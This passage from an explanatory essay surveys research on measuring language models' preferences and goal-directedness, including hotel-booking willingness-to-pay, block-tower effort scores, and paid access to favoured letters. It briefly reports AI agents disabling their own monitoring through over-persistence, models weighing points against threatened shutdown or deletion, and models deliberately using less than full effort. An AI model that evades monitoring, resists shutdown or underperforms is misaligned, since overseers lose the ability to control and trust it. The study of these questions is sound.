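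In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) did the same for 28 models, using 179 real hotels in New York. Five models were unusable because they picked whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time. For the others, Kireyev calculated how much each would pay for one more point on a ten-point review score, starting from a price of $250 a night. Among the 20 models with clear enough preferences, the amount ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini.

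Models with very different weights could have similar exchange rates. GPT-4.1 Mini's weight on price was 5.68, and Qwen3 4B's was 1.56 on the part of the test where Kireyev reports both of its weights. GPT-4.1 Mini's weight on reviews was also more than three times as large as Qwen3 4B's, so the difference in scale almost cancels. The exchange rates were $119 per review point for GPT-4.1 Mini and $128 for Qwen3 4B.

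Kireyev then asked whether more capable models have different preferences, measuring capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (version 4.1), a public score that puts open and proprietary models on one scale. Across the 18 usable models it covers, the index had a correlation of 0.63 with decisiveness, meaning how well the hotels' features predicted a model's choices. It had no significant correlation with willingness to pay, so more capable models didn't lean consistently towards cheaper or better hotels. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the full model would pay $107 for a review point and the smallest version would pay $500.

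With only 18 models, a moderate link between capability and willingness to pay could easily have gone unnoticed. The link between capability and decisiveness is also weak among open models alone, perhaps because most of them score between 1 and 7 out of 100 on the index, a range too narrow to distinguish them well.

A low κ can mean that a model is following something the researcher hasn't measured, so κ isn't quite a measure of decisiveness. Kireyev ran every model at a temperature of 0, with no random sampling. A model that always booked the hotel whose name came first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent, but it would score as indecisive because the analysis doesn't include names. A low score can have the same cause in people and animals, but we usually can't remove the randomness from their choices to check.

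Exchange rates avoid the problem of scale, but they can change a lot with the prompt. Phi-4 Mini would pay $1,020 for a review point when it answered directly and $147 when it reasoned first. In the Hong Kong study, leaving out a short description of the club's breakfast and cocktails cut what the models would pay for access by about half. When Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night.

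No room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200, so Gemini could not have paid that figure. An exchange rate becomes huge when its denominator, here the weight given to price, is close to zero, and a user whose company pays for everything has little reason to care about price. Gemini may have valued the club no more than before, just as richer travellers may pay more to save a minute without valuing the minute more.

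With another user, a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. This made its preferences impossible to estimate with the noisy-choice rule, for the same reason that we couldn't find a best β for the dog that always took the meat.

Preferences can also fail to carry over from simple choices to more complicated ones. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which their own payoff conflicted with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. They estimated what each model valued separately from how it made decisions, including how precisely it followed its values, how often it chose without regard to them and how far ahead it planned. Preferences from standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict the models' choices in the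 games, but preferences estimated from one game helped predict choices in another.

Separating these influences is worthwhile because a model that plans only one move ahead can look selfish when it is just short-sighted. But separating them doesn't determine the scale of utility, because lower precision can still offset larger utilities.

### Rewards and the penalty for changing

We might hope to learn the scale of a model's utilities from its developers, since they often train it with numerical rewards. But usually they also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that it doesn't lose other abilities while chasing the reward. The training then tries to maximise

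average reward − λ × distance from the original model

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the new probability of each answer divided by its original probability, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities.

Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0, and λ is 0.5. If the model doesn't change, it scores 0.5. If it always writes A, it gets the full reward minus a penalty of 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35, and scores 0.65. It scores highest when it writes A about 88% of the time, which gives an average reward of 0.88, a penalty of 0.16 and a score of 0.72.

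In general, the best possible result of this training is

new odds of A over B = original odds × exp([reward for A − reward for B] / λ)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. Control theorists had found versions of it by 2007, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

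In the example, the reward gap is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the odds become e² to one, or 7.4 to one. If the developer multiplies both the rewards and λ by a thousand, the three scores become 500, 650 and 720. Writing A 88% of the time is still best, so the training should produce the same model, because only the reward divided by λ matters. Multiplying the rewards alone by a thousand would teach the model to write A practically every time, but so would dividing λ by a thousand. We therefore can't tell how strongly a model wants something from the size of its rewards.

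We can't determine even this ratio from the trained model's choices unless we also know how the original model chose. A model that writes A at odds of 7.4 to one may have learned to do so from rewards, or it may have done so before training. If we have both models, we can divide the trained model's odds by the original model's and work out the reward gap divided by λ, provided training reached the result the formula predicts.

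Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to choose which of eight safety tests to run next and, in a separate task, to choose the next step in checking a physics calculation. They trained it in eight rounds and, in each round, measured the penalty from the model that the previous round had produced. If each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, eight rounds should have the same effect as a single round with an eighth of the penalty.

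The direction of the changes fitted the formula fairly well, with a correlation between predicted and measured changes in probability of 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics task. But the model behaved as if the penalty were 3.04 times as large as expected in the safety tests and 3.45 times in the physics task. Song and Zhu attribute this to training that stopped before the model had fully adjusted. When the penalty was at least four times as large, the model had less adjusting to do in each round and came close to the formula.

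If training has raised a model's log-odds of choosing A by 2, the reward gap could have been 2 with a λ of 1. It could also have been 1 with a λ of 1 and two rounds of training, or much larger with training that stopped early. Even the ratio of reward to penalty depends on the whole training process, including how long it lasted, so we can't read it from the rewards that the developers wrote down.

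We can still compare the effects of training within one model. After training on the safety tests, Qwen3.5-9B chose the rewarded tests more often, but its choices in the physics task hardly changed. Lowering the temperature would have made its choices more consistent in both. The training therefore strengthened its preference for some tests relative to its preferences in the physics task. Similarly, we could say that Ada had come to like tea more if she climbed further for it but no further for dinner.

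## Language models that stop measuring too soon

A language model that does a task badly may be unable to do better, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. MEG can't tell these apart, because a clumsy agent's moves look random however hard it is trying. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate them by comparing how well a model does with how well it could have done. Their score is

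(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of capability − random performance)

In a hypothetical example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, which are 5, 5, 7.8, 8.2 and 9 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 14 cm on average. The tallest possible tower is 17.2 cm, but the model can only measure the blocks roughly. Even if it measured as well as it can, it would sometimes confuse the 7.8 cm block with the 8.2 cm one, and its towers would average 17 cm. Its towers actually average 16 cm, so its score is (16 − 14)/(17 − 14), or 2/3.

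A model that averaged 17 cm would score 1 even though it didn't always build the tallest tower, because the score accounts for how poorly it measures. A model that performs at chance scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the model could do. Recording the heights in millimetres or adding 50 cm to every tower would not change the score.

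Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle their awkward case of a stone that craves cheese. A stone can't move, so a fair measure shouldn't count its failure to reach the cheese against it. But the formula doesn't give the stone a score, because the stone's actual, random and best possible performance are all the same, so we would have to divide zero by zero.

### Estimating what a model could do

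The experiments take place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can ask for a measurement of any block, but the readings vary randomly around the true height, with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The instructions explain that repeated measurements give a better idea of the height and that there is no limit on them. There are four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model measures the blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them.
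- In Cognitive Effort, it learns the heights at the start and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. It only has to state its answer.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the model has to measure the blocks itself.

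To estimate a model's capability, Everitt and colleagues test it on parts of these tasks separately. For Information Gathering, the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a model that measures this well throughout the task. The simulation takes the blocks from a real run and adds to each true height an error drawn at random from those the model made on single blocks. It picks the two blocks that now seem tallest and records their combined true height. The average over 10,000 simulated towers is their estimate of how the model would perform if it fully used its capability.

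The other tasks require more abilities. Five blocks can make two towers in 15 ways, so the researchers also test how many of these a model can list, how accurately it calculates the heights, whether it picks the best option from a list, and whether it can build the towers it is asked for. If a model can list only ten, the simulation gives it a random ten of the 15 to choose from.

This works only if a task divides cleanly into parts and the results on the parts predict the result on the whole, as Thomas Kwa points out in *GDM paper*, a post about the study. Few ordinary jobs are like this. The model also has to understand how the parts fit together, or its failure will reflect bad planning. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always understood how to do the tasks, although on the three tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first arrangement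 might not be the best.

### One reading of each block

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and every part 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers tried models that reason at length before answering, but had to drop them because they often invented the environment's replies.

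Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the difference was too small to be sure. Most of the others fell clearly short on at least some tasks, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. But several models scored about 1 on Cognitive Effort. Kwa considers the test mostly saturated, with almost no room for a stronger model to score higher, because by his reading the two best models score over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%.

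The models fell short mainly because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when it was going to build something than when it only had to find a block's height. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

Taking fewer readings per block isn't always a sign of low effort, however. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, then took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest. It averaged only 2.5 readings per block, but it divided them sensibly, since the exact heights of short blocks don't matter for a tall tower. The model built the best tower. Everitt and colleagues recognise that measuring less would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks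 as well as possible, but most models didn't.

The score also differed from task success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built towers about as well in the full task as when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did no better than the others at the full task, and they scored lower because they were almost perfect at building when tested on that alone.

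The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues think this suggests that goal-directedness is a property of a model and doesn't depend much on the task. This agreement is encouraging, but the tasks are not very independent. The simulations for three of them use the same tests of listing and comparing towers, and two use the same test of measuring, so an error in estimating one of these abilities would affect more than one score in the same direction. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks from dozens of fields.

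### When another reading isn't worth it

Suppose a model is building a tower and has to decide which of two blocks is taller. One is 8 cm tall and the other is 9 cm, so choosing wrongly makes the tower 1 cm shorter. The model measures both blocks the same number of times and picks the one with the higher average.

| Readings of each block | Chance of choosing the shorter block | Average height gained by the last pair of readings |
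|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 20.3% | 3.0 mm |
| 2 | 12.0% | 0.83 mm |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.45 mm |
| 4 | 4.8% | 0.27 mm |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.17 mm |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.11 mm |
| 7 | 1.4% | 0.07 mm |

Let V be the value to the model of a millimetre of tower, and c the cost of taking another pair of readings. The model should keep measuring as long as V times the expected gain in millimetres exceeds c. (A real model doesn't know the heights and would have to estimate the gain.) If V is 1 and c is 0.2, it stops after four readings of each block, because the expected gain from a fifth pair is only 0.17. If we double V, a fifth and a sixth pair become worthwhile. If we double c as well, the model stops after four again.

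Halving c also makes the model stop after six measurements. The score corrects for how accurately a model can measure, but it still depends on the ratio of value to cost, as Ada's climb did.

The instructions set no limit on measurements and no penalty for them, so a model that wanted the tallest tower would have no reason to stop measuring unless there were some other cost. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this cost might come from training. Developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which could conflict directly with stacking blocks precisely. They reply that people and animals are in much the same position, since they always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. They think it is still worth measuring how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it has been given.

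The reply is a good defence of the score as a comparison between the task and everything else the model has learned to do. But if the score is such a comparison, we can't tell from a low score whether the model's interest in the task is weak or its habit of brevity is strong. If two developers train the same model for the same task, and only one also rewards short answers, the model rewarded for short answers will probably measure less and score lower. That wouldn't be a good reason to conclude that its developer had failed to teach it to care about towers.

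An experimenter can reduce the problem by setting the cost herself. In one of the tasks given to language models in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a prize is in one of several boxes. Looking inside a box multiplies the final reward by a number γ below 1, and the model can guess at any time. The best rule is to guess once the chance that the prize is in any one box exceeds γ, and otherwise to look inside the most likely box. With two boxes and a γ of 0.9, a model that is 60% sure should look, because it will then know where the prize is and get 0.9 instead of an average of 0.6. A model that is 95% sure should guess. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers, could follow this rule when it was told the probabilities.

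Now there is a right time to stop, so we can tell when a model stops too early or too late. We still can't learn how much the model wants the prize, because the best stopping rule doesn't depend on the prize's value.

When measuring has a known cost, measuring more can also be a worse way to pursue the goal. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which a model pays to inspect options before choosing one. The untrained model inspected all 14, spent 134 and finished with −40.71. After training, the model stopped at eight, spent 27 and finished with 66.29. Both chose the same option, worth 93.29, which was already the best found after the first few inspections. If we measured goal strength by the number of inspections, we would conclude that the untrained model had the stronger goal.

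### Short tasks and full effort

The score also assumes that a model uses its full capability when it does a short task on its own. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks at least need less goal-directedness than long ones. They reason that otherwise the models would all have scored 1, or their worse results on the long tasks would have come from having more text to track.

They tested whether the amount of text was the explanation by having the Gemini models do the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models measured each block as a separate job and then built the towers, with at least as much text to deal with as in the ordinary task. The models generally did better this way, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions, so the amount of text is not the full explanation.

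Models can also fail at long tasks by making mistakes partway through. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier answers, the models made more mistakes later on. This didn't happen with models that reasoned first.

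A model could therefore do worse on a long task because its mistakes lead to more mistakes, and the score would count this as weaker goal-directedness. This could explain some of the trouble with building towers, but it hardly explains why Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, since the model hadn't yet made any mistakes.

Even if models put more effort into short tasks than long ones, they may still not put in full effort. In the runs that Everitt and colleagues print, models whose only job was to find the height of a block took between three and five readings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose five to get a better estimate. Averaging five readings still leaves a standard deviation of 4.5% of the block's height. Averaging 20 would reduce it to 2.2%, and Claude is surely capable of doing that.

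This can put models in the wrong order. Say one model measures each block twice when measuring is its only job, and twice in the larger task. It chooses between the 8 cm and 9 cm blocks equally well in both cases, so it scores 1. Another model takes seven readings on their own and five in the larger task. Guessing has a 50% chance of being wrong, so we can calculate its score from the chances in the table:

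(50 − 3.2) / (50 − 1.4) ≈ 0.96

The second model scores lower even though it measures more than twice as often in the larger task and makes about a quarter as many mistakes. The formula counts the first model's low effort as a lack of ability.

Everitt and colleagues give some evidence against their own assumption. They propose the number of readings a model takes of a single block as another measure of goal-directedness, because each extra reading helps less than the last and the model can stop at any time. Psychologists similarly test how long people keep working for shrinking returns. The median number of readings ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main score. But if the number of readings reflects how goal-directed a model is, so does the accuracy of its estimates, and the researchers use that accuracy to calculate what the model is capable of.

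A better test would try to improve the models' performance on the short tasks. Researchers could require 20 readings of each block, or reward the models for precision, and use the best result as the estimate of capability. The models might still be capable of better results, but this test would detect those that use less than full effort on every task.

The simulation could also underestimate how well a model would do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might find the larger task more motivating than its parts, or notice an earlier mistake while working on a later step.

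Telling ability from effort is especially hard when a model has to gather information. Partly for this reason, Arghal and colleagues let their model see the whole grid. They had found that even leading models did poorly when shown only part of a grid, and often revisited the same places for no purpose.

### Telling a model to go for it

If the models aren't using their full ability, encouragement might improve their results. In one version of Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it". In another, they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model did much worse than the simulation suggested it could.

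In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such messages on five models, with tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. Messages that called the task pointless or hopeless reliably led to shorter and worse answers. Messages meant to motivate the models had mixed effects, and when they helped, they improved effort more than quality. Threatening the models with losing money generally worked better than promising that they would earn it. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits on what models can do may be due to low effort. If so, tests of capability, including those with blocks, may often underestimate models.

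These messages change different things. An offer of $1,000 would raise the value of success to a model that cared about money. The hopeless message told models that the task was probably too hard for them and that effort would make no difference. A model that believed this could want to succeed just as much and still do less, like the pessimistic spaniel at the gate. A model may also treat a discouraging message as an instruction to keep its answer short.

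The researchers also had the models rate their own motivation from 0 to 100. When a model consistently chose one task over another, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. But the ratings don't give us a common unit. A model that rates a task at 80 and another that rates it at 60 may just use the scale differently, as people do.

### Giving up, losing count and carrying on

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by knocking down the models' towers. A model had to stack 15 blocks, but at some point the tower fell, and the model could then stop or start again. In one run, an older version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11, wrote that it was determined to finish, and stacked all 15. Ranking the models by average tower height gave similar results to ranking them by the main score, except among the Gemini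 models.

The message about the fall attributed it to strong winds that were making construction very difficult, and GPT-4 gave the wind as its reason for stopping. If it thought the next tower would fall too, stopping was reasonable however much it wanted to finish. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have wanted the tower more, or it may have thought the next one was less likely to fall.

Tests of newer models show that we can easily mistake poor record-keeping for a lack of persistence. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models to find a set number of items in collections of code, such as 100 files that fit a description. They kept the items easy so that failures would be less likely to reflect a lack of ability. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine tasks in each 100-item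 condition.

GPT-5.4 completed 30.6% of tasks in a simpler set-up and 69.4% when software kept track of what it had already submitted and moved it on to new pages of results. Software that only stopped models from finishing early helped much less. In a separate set of tasks where models had to make small corrections to data, this software didn't help them complete any, while software that tracked the remaining work helped them complete 25% to 50%. This suggests that giving up too soon wasn't the only reason the models failed. Many of them kept going but submitted the same items again.

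An agent can also persist for too long. Under the stopping rule, this can happen because the agent values its task unusually highly, or because it values the task an ordinary amount but cares very little about what it damages by continuing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested in October 2026 that some misconduct by its agents might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

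## A language model that pays to read the letters it prefers

We can also measure a language model's preferences by charging it for something it likes. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. When asked what they would like most, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 usually named topics such as consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

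They then put each model in a simulated building with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters to the model on a single theme:

- Theme A was the topics that the model had said it liked.
- Theme B was coding problems.
- Theme C was repetitive tasks, such as making lists.
- Theme D was criticism and belittling remarks.

The model first toured the rooms and saw the opening words of every letter. It could then enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. It replied to every letter it read.

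Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions, for 90 sessions in all. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or ten for Sonnet 3.7. In the first condition, the model could explore freely. In the second, it received 200 coins and, once it had read four letters, had to pay 20 coins to enter the room for theme A, 10 for B or C, and 2 for D. In the third, again after four letters, it earned 2 coins for entering the room for theme A, 10 for B or C, and 20 for D.

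The table shows how many of the letters in an average session were on Theme A.

| | Free | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 of 10.7 (43%) | 6.0 of 16.6 (36%) | 3.6 of 11.1 (32%) |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 of 17.4 (56%) | 3.8 of 13.7 (28%) | 2.5 of 10.1 (25%) |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 2.7 of 10.2 (26%) | 3.3 of 12.2 (27%) | 2.3 of 11.8 (19%) |

When the rooms were free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 behaved as their answers had suggested. Opus 4 went to Theme A first in nine sessions out of ten, and Sonnet 4 in all ten. Sonnet 3.7 read about a quarter of its letters in Theme A, as we would expect from a model with no favourite among four rooms.

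Once the models could earn coins, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read more letters of criticism (4.6 and 5.8) than letters on their favourite topics. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics (Theme A, 3.6) than letters of criticism (Theme D, 3.3).

### More letters but a smaller share

When letters on its favourite theme became the most expensive, Opus 4 read more of them, with the average rising from 4.6 to 6.0. But its reading on the other three themes combined rose faster, from 6.1 letters to 10.6, so the favourite theme's share of all letters read fell from about 43% to 36%.

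When Opus 4 had to pay, its preference grew if we measure it by the number of letters it read, but shrank if we measure it by their share of the total. With only ten sessions in each condition, chance could easily have produced either change. Even with thousands of sessions, we would still have to choose between the two measures, and neither is obviously right. The number of letters depends on how much the model reads altogether, and the share depends on how much it likes the other rooms.

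Opus 4 may have read more in total because it paid to enter a room and could then read as many letters as it liked, which gave it a reason to read several before leaving. It also had time to spare, since it spent much of each session standing still and writing reflections.

Ranking the models by average spending gives yet another order. Sonnet 4 spent the most, at 70 coins, even though its favourite theme's share had halved. Opus 4 spent 46 (in the eight sessions with a recorded balance) and Sonnet 3.7 spent 27. Sonnet 4 sometimes paid to enter the Theme A room repeatedly without reading anything there, which looks more like confusion than enthusiasm.

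We also can't conclude that a letter on Theme A was worth 20 coins to Opus 4. In one session it read four of them but spent only 2 coins, finishing with 198. It therefore never paid to enter that room, and must have read the letters before the charge began or by staying in the room after it did. Over the eight sessions with a recorded balance, it read 50 letters on Theme A but spent only enough to have paid for that room at most 15 times.

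Tagliabue and Dung think that the models' willingness to pay still suggests a strong preference. They note that a 10% price rise cuts consumption of most goods by about 10%, so we might expect a model to almost abandon a room that costs ten times as much as another. But those figures describe what happens when the price of one good changes, and the tenfold difference here is between the prices of two rooms. The favourite room's own price rose from nothing to 20 coins, which we can't express as a percentage increase. The figures also come from shoppers who could have spent their money on something else.

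### What a coin is worth

Let V be the value to a model of entering its favourite room, and m the value of a coin. The model should pay 20 coins if V is greater than 20m. As with Ada's steps, only the ratio of the two values matters. If m is 0, the model will pay 200 coins as readily as 20 for anything it likes even slightly. So a model that pays 20 coins may strongly want to read the letters, or it may not care about money.

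Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save coins or to spend them. The models could spend coins only on entering rooms, and Opus 4 finished with an average of about 154 of its 200 coins, enough for seven more visits to the most expensive room. An agent that cared only about letters would have no use for the leftover coins, so a charge of 20 would give it no reason to stay away.

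However, the models didn't always treat coins as worthless. In the third condition, Sonnet 3.7 collected about 1,150 coins per session, mostly by walking in and out of the Theme D room, though it had nothing to spend them on. It may have learned from descriptions of games that coins are worth collecting. But collecting them took only time, so we can't tell from this how much a coin was worth to it. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, so the price it acted on may not have been the real one.

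Experimenters could give coins a more definite value by making them scarce. If a model had only 40 coins, a visit to the favourite room would use up coins that could have paid for two visits to the coding room. A model that understood this and still chose the favourite room would presumably value one visit there more than two visits to the coding room. This would be a real exchange rate between two kinds of letters, with the coins used only for counting.

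### Giving up points to avoid pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which both sides of the trade were uncertain in this way. The researchers told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. The goal was to get as many points as possible, but choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In one version, the researchers rated this pain from 1 to 10 in the prompt and tested each model 50 times at each level.

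Without the pain, all nine models always chose 3. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ chose 3 when the pain was mild but mostly gave up a point once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. Keeling and colleagues suspect that this was a side effect of efforts to make those models harmless.

The pain level at which a model switches gives its exchange rate between pain and points. How suddenly it switches is a separate measurement. Each extra level of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 80% for GPT-4o. Claude may have given each level of pain more weight, or it may just have chosen its preferred option more consistently.

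The rats in Warden's tunnel felt a shock, whereas these models only read that they would feel pain. The points mattered only because the instructions made them the goal. A model might therefore give up a point because it wants to avoid pain, or because it is imitating a person who would. Keeling and colleagues allow for the second possibility, in which a model represents how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by the prospect of pain itself.

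The models' choices also depended on wording. When the prompt described the pain in words, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a later run of the game in which Google's small model Gemma-2-9b-it avoided pain almost completely at every level. When the prompt offered pleasure for choosing 2, Gemma often chose 2 if the prompt gave the strength of the pleasure as a number, but mostly kept choosing 3 if it gave the strength as a word.

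*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with outcomes that might matter more to an AI system, such as losing computing power, being shut down or being deleted. The researchers tested eight models with six such outcomes, for a total of 48 combinations. They found a large, orderly shift in the model's choices as the outcome became more severe in only five combinations, and no trade-off in 26. In one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the threat of deletion reached about the middle of a ten-point scale.

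They conclude that current models lack unified preferences. That may be true, but a model that takes three points at every level is choosing consistently. It may give the user's goal more weight than anything on the scale, in which case the experiment only sets a limit on its exchange rate.

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly instead of telling it what it will feel. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models read passages about two zones with meaningless names. While a model read about one zone, they added a pattern of internal activity derived from pleasant and unpleasant writing. They then removed the pattern and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The visible text was always the same, but in five of the seven models, a more pleasant pattern made the model more likely to choose the zone it was paired with,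 and a stronger pattern had a larger effect.

This is better evidence than the points game that something inside a model, not just the wording of the prompt, affects its choices. But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the model seems to have stored the pattern as a fact about the zone, not as a memory of how its own visit felt. The doses don't provide a common unit either. Berg and Kaiser set each model's maximum at the strongest dose that still left its writing coherent, so a full dose may not be equally pleasant for two models.

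### Letters, coins and steps of work

To check whether a price reflects a stable preference, we can see whether it agrees with the model's other exchange rates. Suppose we raise the price of a letter until a model buys it only half the time, and this happens at 20 coins. We then offer it coins for work, where each step is putting one list of words in alphabetical order, and find that it will do up to 3 steps for a coin. If V is the value of a letter, m the value of a coin and c the cost of a step, then

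V = 20m and m = 3c, so V = 60c.

The model should therefore do up to 60 steps for a letter when we leave coins out. If it stops at 25, no fixed values for the letter, the coin and the step can explain all three results.

The test would also identify a model that doesn't value coins, because it would pay any number of them for a letter but wouldn't sort a single list to earn one.

A model with stable preferences could still fail if we ran the test badly. The sixtieth list may be more tedious than the third, so we should also ask how many lists the model will sort for 20 coins at once. If the answer is 45, then a letter should be worth 45 steps instead of 60. We also need to allow for measurement error. If we know only that a letter is worth between 18 and 22 coins, and a coin between 2.5 and 3.5 steps, then any result from 45 to 77 steps is consistent with those two measurements.

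Each trade should be in a separate conversation, because a model that could see its earlier answers might just multiply 20 by 3. Earlier choices can also change the rate. In the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues found that showing models examples of expensive past choices raised what they would pay, and showing them cheap ones lowered it.

The kind of work matters too. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then do the one they chose. When output lengths were the same across tasks, the models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. So we can't measure work just by counting the tokens a model writes, and a step has to be the same task in every trade.

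Some models may not work harder for things they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. But when the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

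The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, and doing better work isn't the same as sorting more lists. Still, the result suggests that some models with consistent rankings would fail the test because they wouldn't do extra work for a letter.

A model that passed with many kinds of letters, work and prompts would have stable exchange rates. We could use two of its trades to predict a third, and we would know that it hadn't paid 20 coins just because coins meant nothing to it. But we still wouldn't know how much it wanted a letter in absolute terms, because multiplying the values of the letter, the coin and the step by a thousand would leave its trades unchanged, as it did with Ada's.

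Passing the test wouldn't show that the model feels anything either. A short program with a stored value for each option could pass perfectly. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that consistent choices let us describe a model as if it used a single scale of value, but don't show that any mechanism inside it uses such a scale to choose. Even if researchers found such a mechanism, it might have nothing to do with pleasure or pain, since a bored participant in an economics experiment can keep track of changing values without enjoying or minding them.

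For evidence of something more like feeling, Iwan Williams would check whether models act to change their own internal states, as people do when they take a painkiller. Berg and Kaiser tried something close to this with one model, OLMo-2-32B. They added a pleasant or unpleasant pattern to its internal activity, without telling it what the change did, and gave it tools to add or remove the pattern. The model didn't tend to add the pleasant pattern, but it regularly removed the unpleasant one, more often at higher doses and more often than it removed random patterns. But it saw what it had written under the pattern's influence before deciding, so it may have removed the pattern because it disliked the writing.
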